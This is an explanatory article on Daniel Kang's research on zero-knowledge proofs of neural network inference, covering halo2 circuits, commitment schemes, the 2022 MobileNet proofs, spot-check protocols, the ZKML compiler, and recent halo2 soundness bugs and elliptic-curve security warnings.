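# Daniel Kang's work on zero-knowledge proofs of neural network inference

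## What a proof of inference shows and how it is built

A zero-knowledge proof of neural network inference is a short file that lets anyone check that a particular neural network produced a particular output, while the network's owner keeps its weights secret. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and inference means running the trained network on a new input. Researchers call the wider field zero-knowledge machine learning. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 representative studies from June 2017 to August 2025 on proofs of training, test scores or inference.

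A customer of a closed model sends an input to a company such as OpenAI and gets back an answer, but sees nothing of the inference that produced it. In *Verified Execution of GPT, Bert, CLIP, and more*, Kang (2023) gave the example of ChatGPT, whose behaviour had changed in spring 2023. Some users suspected that OpenAI had switched to cheaper models to save money, but users had no way to check. Publishing the weights would help, but weights are trade secrets, and those of a model trained on medical records may expose private data.

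Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, worked on this problem with Tatsunori Hashimoto, Ion Stoica and Yi Sun. Their paper *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) gave the first zero-knowledge proof of inference for a network that classifies full-size ImageNet photographs. *ZKML* (2024) describes a compiler that Kang and Stoica later built with Bing-Jyue Chen and Suppakit Waiwitlikhit to produce proofs for many kinds of network.

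Cryptographers already had two well-known ways of computing on secret data, but neither gave customers a practical way to check which model a provider ran. In multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. They must all be online at once, and most protocols assume that a dishonest party will follow the rules and only try to learn the others' inputs, whereas a provider who swaps models breaks the rules. Some protocols do withstand rule-breaking, but Kang and colleagues cite figures of up to 550 GB of communication and 657 seconds of computing per example, on toy datasets. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, which hides the customer's input from the provider but gives the customer no evidence of what the provider ran. Proofs of inference also existed before 2022, but only for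 networks for MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (thumbnail photographs in ten classes).

### The relation

The clearest statement of what the proof establishes comes from Kang and Gan (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, an explainer from April of that year. Three values are public: $C$, $F$ and $O$. $F$ is the input to the model and $O$ is its output. $C$ is a commitment to the weights, meaning a short published value that works like a hash: if anyone alters the weights, the commitment almost certainly changes too. The weights $w$ stay private. Writing $f$ for the network's architecture, the provider proves this:

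$$\text{I know some } w \text{ such that } \mathrm{Commit}(w) = C \text{ and } f(w, F) = O.$$

The provider publishes $C$ once. A customer sends $F$, the provider returns $O$ with a proof $\pi$, and the customer checks $\pi$ against $(C, F, O)$. If the provider instead runs a smaller model with weights $w'$, those weights do not hash to $C$, and the provider cannot make a valid proof from them. The relation ties the answer only to $C$, so somebody has to establish by other means whether $C$ belongs to the advertised model.

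The 2022 system uses a hash called Poseidon, which cryptographers designed to require little computation inside proofs of this type, and the proof covers the hashing as well as the inference. Hashing can also hide the input, so a provider can keep either the weights or the input secret and make the other public, or keep both secret and publish a hash of each. ZKML does not hide the architecture, so everyone learns which layers the network has and in what order.

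The proofs are ZK-SNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). The prover, usually the model provider, makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. Completeness means an honest prover's proof always passes. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the private values beyond what the public values already reveal. The model's answers still carry some information about its weights, as any model's answers do. Succinctness means the proof grows far more slowly than the computation. Kang and Gan put the typical size below 5 kB, even for large models. Non-interactivity means the prover makes the proof alone and anyone can check it later, so a third party who took no part can settle a dispute between provider and customer.

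Knowledge soundness prevents cheating. Informally, it means that a prover with realistic computing power cannot pass the check without having a suitable $w$. A guarantee only that a suitable $w$ exists would be nearly useless here, because a network has millions of weights and a hash has only a few hundred bits, so an astronomical number of weight settings share any given hash. Some of those settings would very probably misclassify the customer's photograph of a dog. Nobody can find them, though, and a proof of knowledge requires the prover to have found one.

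### The grid

To make a ZK-SNARK, the prover first needs the computation as a set of equations, called a circuit. Kang's systems use halo2, a general-purpose proof package whose circuits are rectangular grids. Each cell holds a whole number modulo a 254-bit prime $p$, so arithmetic wraps around at $p$, which is 77 digits long, and $-1$ is the same as $p - 1$. The prover fills the grid with the weights, the input and every intermediate result. The grid is a faithful record of the computation if it satisfies three kinds of constraint.

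A custom gate is a polynomial equation that the cells of a row must satisfy. For multiplication, take columns $a$, $b$, $c$ and a selector column $q$, which holds 1 where the gate applies and 0 elsewhere:

$$q \cdot (a \cdot b - c) = 0.$$

With $q = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, an honest prover writes $c = 12$, and the left side is $12 - 12 = 0$, as required. A prover who writes $c = 13$ gets $12 - 13 = -1$, so the row fails. If $q = 0$, the selector is off and the equation holds whatever values the prover writes in the row.

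Gates check rows one at a time, and real computations carry results from one row to another. Suppose the network has to compute $3 \cdot 4 \cdot 5$:

| Row | $q$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 60 |

The two gates don't require the 12 in column $a$ of row 2 to match the 12 output by row 1. A cheating prover could write 100 there and 500 at the end of the row, and both gates would still pass. A copy constraint prevents this by requiring the two cells to be equal.

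The remaining kind of constraint, the lookup argument, handles operations that polynomials express badly. Neural networks depend on functions such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The circuit's designer computes the function in advance for every value in some range and stores the pairs, such as $(-5, 0)$ and $(7, 7)$, in a table. The lookup argument then checks that the values in two cells of the grid appear as a pair in the table. A one-column table of the numbers from 0 to $N-1$ gives a range check, which rounding needs. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 when rounded down, the prover writes $17 = 5 \cdot 3 + 2$, and the circuit must also check that the remainder lies between 0 and 4. Without that check, the prover could write $17 = 5 \cdot 0 + 17$ and claim that the result is 0.

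### From the grid to a short proof

A verifier who read the whole grid would learn the weights and do as much work as the prover. halo2 avoids both by turning each column into a polynomial. If the grid has $n$ rows, the software picks $n$ fixed points, one per row, and finds the polynomial $a(X)$ that takes the value of cell $a_i$ at the $i$-th point; it treats the other columns the same way. The multiplication gate holds on every row exactly when $q(X)\,(a(X)\,b(X) - c(X))$ is zero at all $n$ points. That happens exactly when some polynomial $h(X)$ satisfies

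$$q(X)\,\big(a(X)\,b(X) - c(X)\big) = h(X)\,(X^n - 1),$$

because halo2 chooses the points so that $X^n - 1$ vanishes on them and nowhere else.

The verifier tests this identity at a single random point $r$. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. For a grid of $2^{20}$ rows, both sides have degree below $2^{22}$ and $r$ can take about $2^{254}$ values, so the chance that a single 13 in place of a 12 goes undetected is less than one in $2^{231}$. Copy constraints and lookups reduce to similar identities with some extra randomness. The prover obtains $r$ by hashing everything written so far, which removes the need for a live verifier. This method, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, relies on the hash being as unpredictable as a real random choice.

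This works only if the prover has fixed the polynomials before learning $r$. The prover therefore publishes a polynomial commitment to each column and later shows that the committed polynomial takes the claimed value at $r$. These commitments fix the contents of one proof's grid and are separate from $C$, which fixes the weights across many proofs.

ZKML offers two schemes, both of which use points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point $G$ by a number $k$, but recovering $k$ from $G$ and $kG$, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is assumed to be infeasible.

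KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, starts from a secret number $\tau$ and a public list $G, \tau G, \tau^2 G, \ldots$ The prover can use the list to compute $p(\tau)G$ for any polynomial $p$ without knowing $\tau$. This point is the commitment. To show that $p(r) = v$, the prover sends a commitment to $(p(X) - v)/(X - r)$, which is a polynomial only if the claim is true. The verifier checks it with a pairing, an operation on certain curves that allows one multiplication between hidden numbers. The proof of the value is a single point regardless of the grid's size.

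The drawback is the trusted setup. Anyone who knows $\tau$ can do that division with ordinary numbers and "prove" a false value, so whoever generates the list must then destroy $\tau$. In practice, many people each contribute a secret, and $\tau$ stays unknown as long as one of them deletes theirs. Chen and colleagues reuse a setup that Privacy Scaling Explorations ran with over 75 participants. It works for every model and proof up to its size limit of $2^{28}$.

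The inner product argument (IPA) needs no secret. Its public list consists of points with no known relation to one another, and the prover commits to a polynomial by multiplying each coefficient by its own point and adding the results. Proving a value of the polynomial takes a series of rounds, each of which halves the length of the problem, so $2^{20}$ coefficients need 20 rounds. The proofs are larger and slower to check. The 2022 paper used IPA.

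Chen and colleagues say only that both schemes need "general, widely used cryptographic assumptions". IPA relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. KZG relies on the stronger $q$-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, that nobody given the list up to $\tau^q G$ can produce a number $c$ together with the point $\frac{1}{\tau + c}G$. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover $\tau$ from the list, so breaking IPA's assumption also breaks KZG's. The weight commitment $C$ adds one more assumption, that nobody can find two sets of weights with the same Poseidon hash.

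### Soundness flaws in halo2 and its gadgets

The proof system guarantees that the constraints hold, but whoever wrote them is responsible for making sure they describe the intended computation. Chen and colleagues leave a formal proof of that outside their scope. A discovery in 2026 showed that such a mismatch can last a long time. The developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash, who wrote halo2, also publish `halo2_gadgets`, a library of ready-made sets of constraints. One of these sets multiplies a curve point by a number in a loop. OSV's vulnerability database entry *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) records that this set was missing a copy constraint and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

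The constraints kept the point the same from one row of the loop to the next but didn't ensure that it was the correct point. As Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56057 · Crates.Io · Halo2 Gadgets+3* (2026) explains, an attacker could have chosen a convenient starting point and spent the same coins repeatedly, leaving no trace on the blockchain because the proofs hide their private inputs. The flaw went live on 31 May 2022. The security researcher Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026, with the help of an Anthropic model according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply*, and Zcash's engineers added the missing constraint within a week. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

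Neural network inference doesn't multiply curve points, so the network circuits that Kang's group describes don't use this gadget. But the same mistake could easily be made in them. If one copy constraint between two layers were missing, a provider could feed the later layer whatever numbers lead to the answer it wants, like the 100 in row 2 above. Honest runs would never reveal the omission, because an honest prover fills in the right value anyway.

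After the fix, two zkSecurity consultants spent a week reviewing the Zcash circuit, its gadgets and the halo2 verifier. Their report, *Audit of Zcash* (2026), lists no problem that affects the deployed protocol. At the client's request, they did not review the library's SHA-256 gadgets, which they noted have serious known soundness issues. zkSecurity had earlier found a more worrying fault, in the proof system itself. *Uncovering the Query Collision Bug in Halo2* explains that the fault arises when a circuit queries the same polynomial at the same point more than once. It affected both the Zcash version of halo2 and the Privacy Scaling Explorations fork. Both teams have patched it, and zkSecurity knew of no production circuit that it affected.

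### The elliptic-curve warnings of December 2026

The hardness assumptions came into doubt in early December 2026. In a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, and said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. The NSA did not publish the discoveries. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from a close reading of the advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Pairings, on which KZG depends, may also be on the NSA's list of things to replace first, but the source for this is weak. It is a summary that AI agents wrote from a French press article, Le Fil IA's *Filippo Valsorda déduit de l'avis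 de la NSA que les courbes elliptiques* (2026).

There are only rumours about how much weaker elliptic curves may be. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports speculation that a new algorithm cuts the security of an $N$-bit curve from $N/2$ bits to $N/3$. That would reduce the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85, and Cook roughly estimates that an attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. British officials see "no immediate threat".

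If the rumour is right, both of ZKML's commitment schemes lose the same security margin, since their curves are about this size. An attacker would also have to pay only once. The KZG list is public and shared by everyone, so a single discrete logarithm yields $\tau$, which would let the attacker forge a proof for any model that uses that setup. IPA's points are also fixed, and knowing one relation among them is enough to forge values. Passing off a cheap chatbot as an expensive one would not be worth $100 million, but the attack might be worth that much if the proofs are used to secure large payments or for a government's checks on a frontier model. Proofs that a verifier received and dated before such an attack existed would still count as evidence.

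The NSA's remedy does not help much here. Valsorda reads the agency's term "post-quantum cryptography" as meaning two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which replace key exchange and digital signatures. Neither is a polynomial commitment. Commitment schemes that use only hash functions avoid elliptic curves, usually with much larger proofs, but ZKML supports only KZG and IPA.

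## How the 2022 paper proved an ImageNet classifier and priced spot checks

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Kang and colleagues chose MobileNet v2, a small classifier that Google designed for phones. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small blocks of weights across the image, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Two settings, width and image resolution, control its size. Width is the fraction of the full number of weight blocks that each layer keeps. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the version with width 0.35 and 96-pixel images does about 11 million multiplications per photograph. The largest version that Kang and colleagues proved, with width 0.75 and 192-pixel images, does 153 million.

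### The circuit for MobileNet

A standard convolutional network has six kinds of operation, but the circuit only has to implement four. Batch normalization rescales a layer's results by fixed constants, so Kang and colleagues fold those constants into the weights of the neighbouring convolution. Softmax turns the final scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the circuit outputs the raw scores instead. The remaining four operations are convolutions, fully connected layers, residual connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one) and ReLU.

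Networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which are very expensive to imitate with whole numbers modulo a prime. Kang and colleagues therefore start from a quantized network, which stores each weight and each activation (a number that a layer passes on) as an 8-bit integer. A stored integer $w_{\text{quant}}$ stands for the real number

$$w = (w_{\text{quant}} - z) \cdot s,$$

where the zero point $z$ is the integer that represents zero and the scale factor $s$ is the size of one step. With $z = 128$ and $s = 0.1$, a stored 130 means 0.2. The scale factor is itself a floating-point number, so the circuit replaces it with a fraction $a/b$ of two whole numbers.

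Nearly all the arithmetic then goes through two custom gates. The dot-product gate takes $N$ inputs and $N$ weights from one row of the grid and enforces

$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{N} (x_j - z) \cdot w_j.$$

Because $N$ is fixed, the circuit pads shorter dot products with zero weights. It splits longer ones over several rows, and copy constraints carry the partial results to an addition gate. A dot-product gate with all weights set to 1 could also add them, but the addition gate needs half as many cells.

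Take a single activation with inputs 130, 140 and 120, zero point 128 and weights 3, 2 and −1. Subtracting the zero point gives 2, 12 and −8, so

$$c = 2 \cdot 3 + 12 \cdot 2 + (-8)(-1) = 38.$$

This sum is on the wrong scale for the next layer. Suppose the correct scaling factor is $a/b = 1/2$. A division gate reduces 38 to 19, and the result then goes through a clipped ReLU, a ReLU that also caps values at 255 so that they fit into 8 bits again. The lookup table holds input-output pairs such as $(19, 19)$ and $(300, 255)$. A prover who wants the next layer to receive 25 would need the pair $(19, 25)$, which is not in the table. The prover can't claim that the division gave 25 either, because $38 = 2 \cdot 25 - 12$ and a remainder can't be negative.

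Scale factors differ from layer to layer, so building the rescaling into the table would require a new table for almost every layer. Kang and colleagues instead use the same $b$ everywhere and vary only $a$, so the whole network can use the same division gate and table. This loses some precision. With $b = 8$, for example, a layer whose true factor is 0.30 must use $2/8 = 0.25$. In a later version of the paper, submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference, Kang and colleagues say that sharing the table can reduce accuracy by as little as 0.1% and saves more than half of the computation.

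A translation program reads a model in TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones, and lays out the circuit's rows automatically. It fills the rows of existing gates before creating new ones, because extra columns and gates make the proof slower.

### Proving times and accuracy

Kang and his colleagues made their first measurements on an AWS r6i.32xlarge, a rented server with 128 virtual processors and 1 TB of memory. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test photographs whose correct class is among the five the network scores highest.

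| Width, image size | Top-5 accuracy | Setup | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 96 pixels | 59.1% | 93.9 s | 163.2 s | 0.74 s | 6,528 bytes |
| 0.5, 224 pixels | 75.7% | 937.7 s | 1,530.7 s | 6.32 s | 7,552 bytes |
| 0.75, 192 pixels | 79.2% | 1,341.2 s | 2,457.5 s | 10.27 s | 5,952 bytes |

Setup happens once per architecture and does not depend on the weights, but every input needs its own proof and check. Proving time is nearly proportional to the number of multiplications, at 15 to 16 seconds per million for all three networks, using TensorFlow's counts. At that rate, the standard full-width MobileNet, with 300 million multiplications, would need about 80 minutes for one photograph. The ICLR submission reports shorter times, from 92.0 to 850.7 seconds, on AWS's g4dn machines, which have graphics processors. Other groups have since made halo2 proofs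 more efficient. For example, *TeleSparse* (2025) reports 46% less proving time on the same model.

The proofs in the table do not commit to the weights, so they would be of little use to a customer. They show only that the prover knows some weights with which a MobileNet gives this answer, and a cheat can easily make up such weights. Kang and colleagues estimate that hashing the weights inside the proof takes about as much work as the inference itself, so a usable proof for the smallest network would take more than five minutes on the same machine. The estimate probably fits the smallest network best. Hashing work grows with the number of weights, which rises only from 1.66 million to 2.61 million across the three networks, while the number of multiplications increases fourteenfold.

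The paper does not compare the accuracy of its proved networks with that of the ordinary networks. Kang and colleagues call the loss from using low-precision fractions slight, but TensorFlow lists top-5 accuracies of 70.4%, 86.4% and 88.9% for ordinary versions of these three networks, which is 10 to 11 points higher than the proved versions. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the 8-bit format and how much from the fractions. The provider has to serve the less accurate network. If it answered customers with the ordinary one and used the circuit only in disputes, the two would sometimes give different results, and an honest provider would then be unable to prove its answer.

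### The comparison with earlier systems

Kang and colleagues report that earlier systems would take 10 to 1,000 times as long to prove the smallest MobileNet. They claim "one to four orders of magnitude" in the introduction, but their own figures support at most three. They could not reproduce any of the earlier systems, so they relied on published times. For Zen and vCNN, they used the proving time of the largest network in each paper as a lower bound, because those networks needed fewer operations than MobileNet. The times were 20,000 seconds for Zen and 172,800 seconds for vCNN. This approach is reasonable, though the hardware differed.

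The figure for the closest competitor is much less reliable. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *zkCNN*, proved VGG16, a network with 15 million parameters, in 88.3 seconds. Kang and colleagues scaled this up to 1,597 seconds for the smallest MobileNet, which has a ninth as many parameters, and they do not explain how. On the thumbnail images that zkCNN used, VGG16 does roughly 313 million multiplications, 28 times as many as the smallest MobileNet. Scaling by multiplications alone would reduce zkCNN's time to about 3 seconds. That is surely too low, since MobileNet has more layers, larger images and differently structured convolutions, but the claimed tenfold lead over zkCNN still has no firm basis. The 2022 system's proofs are shorter, at 6 to 8 kB against 341 kB, and it proved full-size ImageNet classifiers, which earlier systems had not.

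### Three protocols

Most services cannot prove every answer at these speeds, so Kang and colleagues designed protocols that use a few proofs and money at risk to keep the provider honest. Each protocol must meet two requirements, validity and viability. Validity means that the promised property holds if the protocol runs to the end. Viability means that parties who care only about money will choose to take part and will not gain by cheating.

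Kang and colleagues seem to name the wrong cryptographic assumption for the validity of their proofs. They assume that nobody can compute the order of a random group element, which is the number of times one must combine the element with itself to reach the neutral element. They take this assumption from *Transparent SNARKs from DARK Compilers* by Bünz, Fisch and Szepieniec (2019), who built a different commitment scheme on groups whose size nobody knows. The halo2 scheme uses a group of prime order, as Zcash's *Polynomial commitment using inner product argument* specifies, so every element except the neutral one has that same, publicly known order. Its security relies instead on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. The mistake is only in the description and does not weaken the software, but it also appears in the ICLR submission.

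The spot-check protocols are viable only if both parties are economically rational and an automatic escrow service holds their money and pays it out by fixed rules. The basic versions assume that neither party will stop responding or accept a loss just to hurt the other.

A customer wants to verify a secret model's accuracy before buying it or paying for its predictions. The provider first commits to the architecture and weights, so it can't tune the model to the test. The customer then publishes a hash of $N$ labelled test examples, so it can't swap in harder ones later. Let $E$ be the cost of obtaining one labelled example, $Z$ the cost of one proof and $P$ the cost of one ordinary inference, with $E > Z > P$. Each side puts $2NE$ into escrow, plus a small fee $\varepsilon$ for the escrow service.

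The customer then sends the test set. The provider can run the model privately and withdraw if it won't reach the target, in which case the customer loses $NP$. A provider who continues must send all $N$ outputs with proofs. If the model reaches the target, the customer pays $2NZ$; otherwise the provider forfeits $2NE$ to the customer.

Because providers receive a payment for withdrawing, somebody without a decent model could repeatedly sign up, withdraw and collect $NP$. Kang and colleagues propose that customers avoid any provider who withdraws more than 1% of the time. To stay within that limit, a cheating provider would need to run 99 sham tests with an accomplice for every real customer it exploits, and each sham test costs $2\varepsilon$ in fees. If $\varepsilon = NP/99$, the sham tests cost $2NP$ for a gain of $NP$.

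Providers must also deposit a stake of $1000 N_1 E$ per model, where $N_1$ is a number of examples set by the marketplace. This makes it expensive for one party to pose as many providers. The deal has to be worth more than the stake. A proof costs about $0.167 and $E$ must be higher than that, so even $N_1 = 100$ means a stake above $16,700. A stake that large may suit the sale of a whole model, but it hardly suits a small order for predictions.

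In an appendix, Kang and colleagues drop the assumptions that no one acts out of spite or stops responding. The provider first runs its model on $N_1$ randomly chosen test examples and proves its results only on the rest, and the escrow fee is higher. Anyone who stops responding loses money, and by their calculation, a provider that harms customers out of spite pays 99 times the damage it does.

**Contested predictions.** Once the customer trusts the model's accuracy, it buys predictions in rounds of $K$ inputs:

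1. The customer puts $2KZ$ into escrow and the provider puts in $\beta KZ$, where the two agree on a $\beta$ of at least 2.
2. The customer gives the escrow service hashes of the inputs and sends the inputs to the provider, who checks them against the hashes.
3. The provider returns its predictions without proofs, and the customer gives the escrow service a hash of the inputs together with the predictions.
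4. Until the round ends, the customer may contest any $K_1$ of the predictions, and the provider must then prove them.
5. If the proofs match the hashes, the customer loses $2K_1Z$. If they don't match, or if the provider can't produce them, the provider loses its whole deposit.

(Both versions of the paper print the provider's loss as $\beta ZP$, but the deposit is $\beta KZ$.)

In the third step, only the customer submits the hash of the predictions, and the provider does not confirm it. A dishonest customer could therefore hash a prediction that the provider never made, contest it and collect the deposit. The provider could prevent this by signing each batch of predictions.

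A customer who believes the provider is honest expects to lose money on every contest. If that customer cares only about money, they will stop contesting, and cheating becomes profitable again. The protocol works best when customers commit to checking a fixed share of predictions, whether or not they trust the provider.

The third protocol, document retrieval, is meant for courts and freedom-of-information requests. A judge orders one party, the responder, to hand over every document that a given classifier marks as relevant. The responder publishes hashes of all its documents before the requester sends the classifier, so it can't tailor the collection to the classifier. It then runs the classifier, proves the results against the hashes and hands over the matching documents, while the others stay private. The protocol uses no escrow. If a check turns up a wrong result, the requester can ask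 the judge to make the responder release everything.

The proof can't show that the hashed files are the real ones, since a responder could hash random images at the start. Government documents could carry a digital signature from the day they're created. For private files, Kang and colleagues suggest that the judge let the requester inspect a random sample. But the ICLR submission gives the wrong formula for how much tampering the sample could miss. Its formula, $\exp((1-\delta)/N)$, can't be a fraction of the documents because it is greater than 1 for any sample size $N$ and any error probability $\delta$ below 1. If all $N$ samples are genuine, the correct bound is $1 - \delta^{1/N}$.

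### The price of a spot check

Making and checking one proof for the smallest MobileNet, with the weights committed, costs about $0.167 on rented cloud hardware. The total cost depends on what the customer wants to establish.

| Purpose | Precision as printed | Samples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | within 5% | 600 | $99.93 |
| Accuracy | within 2.5% | 2,396 | $399.08 |
| Accuracy | within 1% | 14,979 | $2,494.90 |
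| Tampering | at most 5% | 72 | $11.99 |
| Tampering | at most 2.5% | 183 | $30.48 |
| Tampering | at most 1% | 366 | $60.96 |

The accuracy figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over $N$ random samples is likely to stray from the true value. The probability that the measured accuracy is more than $\varepsilon$ too high is at most $\exp(-2N\varepsilon^2)$ (here $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error, no longer the escrow fee). Setting this to 5% gives

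$$N = \frac{\ln 20}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{2.996}{2 \cdot 0.05^2} \approx 599,$$

or 600 with a little rounding up. Both versions of the paper print the bound as $\exp(-2\varepsilon^2/N)$, in which more samples would make the result *less* certain. The sample sizes fit the correct formula, so this is only a misprint.

Checking for tampering takes far fewer samples because a single false prediction settles the matter. If a provider falsifies a fraction $p$ of its answers, $n$ random checks all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. Kang and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating proportions, which splits the permitted 5% error between a limit above and a limit below. The upper limit therefore gets 2.5%:

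$$(1 - p)^n = 0.025.$$

For $p = 5\%$ this gives 72 samples, as printed, and for 1% it gives about 367, close to the printed 366. For 2.5% it gives 146, but the printed figure is 183, which is the answer for 2%. The ICLR submission also has 183, so the 2.5% label is probably wrong in both versions. A customer who only wants an upper limit could apply the whole 5% error allowance to it, and would then need 299 samples for the 1% row, at about $50.

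These numbers don't depend on how many predictions the customer buys, so spot checks add proportionally less to the price of a large order. Kang and colleagues compare the cost of spot checks with the price of Google Cloud Vision, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 images. A million images would cost $1,500, and 366 proofs would add $60.96 in total, or about 4%. Proving every image would cost about $167,000.

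The 4% overhead is based on the assumption that Google's model costs no more to prove than the smallest MobileNet, which puts the right class in its top five only 59% of the time. Proving the largest of the three MobileNets takes 15 times as long. At the same hourly price, the overhead would be between 34% and 61%, depending on how the cost of hashing grows. The protocol raises the overhead further because a customer pays $2Z$, twice the cost of a proof, for each contest that finds nothing wrong. Even with the smallest MobileNet, 366 such contests cost $122, or 8%. The ICLR submission lowers the cost of a proof to about $0.106 and the quoted overhead to 2.4%, with the same assumption about Google's model.

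The deposits are a bigger obstacle than the fees. Each side has to put at least $2Z$, or 33 cents, into escrow for every image in a round. Google charges 0.15 cents per image, so each deposit is at least 222 times the price of the predictions, whatever the size of the round. The parties get the money back if all goes well, and short rounds keep the sums small, but few companies would accept such terms for a cheap service.

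Random checks also limit only the rate of tampering. A provider who falsifies one chosen answer in a million has a 0.04% chance of being caught by 366 random checks. The customer needs a reason to suspect that answer, and can then contest it for 33 cents.

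## How the ZKML compiler and the zkml library work

The 2022 system proved inference for one family of image classifiers, using a handful of gates. ZKML accepts many kinds of network, including language models and recommendation systems. It searches for an efficient circuit for each network, because the same operation can have many circuits and which one is most efficient depends on the rest of the network.

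### One operation, several circuits

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 10 columns and $2^{20}$ rows (about a million), in which other arithmetic already fills all but 100 rows. The network needs one more ReLU, on a 16-bit number. There are three ways to add it:

| Method | New columns | Rows per ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 3 | 1 |
| New gate that splits the number into bits | 1 | 4 |
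| Bit splitting with the existing gates | 0 | 32 |

Reusing the existing gates adds no cells, because the 32 rows fit into the 100 spare rows. A new column would add a million cells, even if only one row used it.

Suppose the network needs $2^{18}$ more ReLUs. The existing gates would take $2^{23}$ rows, the new gate $2^{20}$ and the table only $2^{18}$, so Chen and colleagues expect the table to be the best option. It is much better than the existing gates, but its advantage over the new gate is less clear because halo2 requires the number of rows to be a power of two. The grid was nearly full, so both methods increase it to $2^{21}$ rows, and the new gate needs two fewer columns. However, the table leaves about three quarters of the added rows free for other layers.

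### Gadgets

ZKML builds its circuits from gadgets, each a reusable set of constraints for one low-level operation. Operations that only rearrange numbers, such as reshaping an array, add nothing to the circuit, because the software refers to the existing cells in a new order.

The maximum gadget computes $c = \max(a, b)$. It requires $(c-a)(c-b) = 0$, so $c$ must equal one of the two numbers. Two range checks also require $c-a$ and $c-b$ to lie between 0 and $N-1$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 8$, a prover who claims the maximum is 3 gets $c - b = -5$. Modulo $p$, $-5$ is a 77-digit number that is not in the table, so the range check fails.

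Rounded division uses the identity

$$\mathrm{Round}(b/a) = \left\lfloor \frac{2b+a}{2a} \right\rfloor.$$

To divide 18 by 5, the prover writes $41 = 4 \cdot 10 + 1$, which gives 4. The remainder must lie between 0 and 9, so the circuit has to check both bounds, but the paper describes only the upper-bound check. A circuit with that check alone would also accept $41 = 5 \cdot 10 - 9$, which gives a quotient of 5. The paper states the correct range for the remainder just before this, so the omission is probably loose wording rather than a flaw in the software.

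Softmax combines both gadgets. The 2022 circuit could leave it out because it came last, but language models use it inside every attention layer, where the model weighs up the earlier words. For scores $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ it computes

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

ZKML computes softmax in steps, because a single table for the whole vector would be impossibly large. It finds the largest score, subtracts it from all of them (which doesn't change the result), looks up each exponential in a table, adds them up and divides each one by the total. For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a scale factor of 512, the circuit stores 1.0 as 512, and the table returns 512, 188 and 69, which add up to 769. The circuit multiplies each value by 512 before dividing by 769, because whole-number division would otherwise give only 0 or 1 and lose nearly all the information. The results are 341,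 125 and 46, which stand for 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the correct values to two decimal places.

Matrix products need a different trick. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices $W$ and $A$ takes about $n^3$ multiplications. ZKML's prover computes the product $B$ outside the circuit, and the circuit only checks it, with a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. It takes a random vector $r$ and tests whether

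$$Br = W(Ar).$$

This needs three products of a matrix and a vector, or $3n^2$ multiplications. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is 3 million instead of a billion. If any entry of $B$ is wrong, the test still passes with a probability of about $1/p$. As with halo2's random point, the prover must commit to the matrices before it learns $r$. The method saves nothing when $A$ is a single column, as when a language model processes one token (a word or part of a word), because the ordinary product then takes only $n^2$ multiplications.

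### The optimizer

ZKML uses the same implementation for all layers of a type, because choosing a gadget separately for every layer would give exponentially many combinations. For each remaining combination, it tries every number of columns within a range. A simulator calculates exactly how many rows each layout needs, without making a proof. The optimizer then rounds this number up to a power of two, $2^k$, so needing even one row more than a power of two nearly doubles the proving time.

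The optimizer then estimates the proving time, which depends mostly on two operations. A fast Fourier transform (FFT) converts between a column's cell values and the coefficients of its polynomial. A multi-scalar multiplication (MSM) multiplies many curve points by numbers and adds up the results, which is how the prover computes a commitment. The number of FFTs of size $2^k$ is

$$n_{\text{FFT}} = N_i + N_a + 3N_{\text{lk}} + \frac{N_{\text{pm}} + d_{\max} - 3}{d_{\max} - 2},$$

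with the fraction rounded down. Here $N_i$ is the number of public columns, $N_a$ the number of private columns, $N_{\text{lk}}$ the number of lookups and $d_{\max}$ the highest degree of any constraint. The paper calls $N_{\text{pm}}$ the number of permutation constraints; in halo2, this means the number of columns that copy constraints touch.

The prover also computes $n_{\text{FFT}} + 1$ larger transforms, of size $2^{k'}$ with $k' = k + \log_2(d_{\max} - 1)$. A product of several columns has a higher degree than any one of them, so the prover must compute its values at more points. The prover computes $n_{\text{FFT}} + d_{\max} - 1$ MSMs with KZG and one more with IPA.

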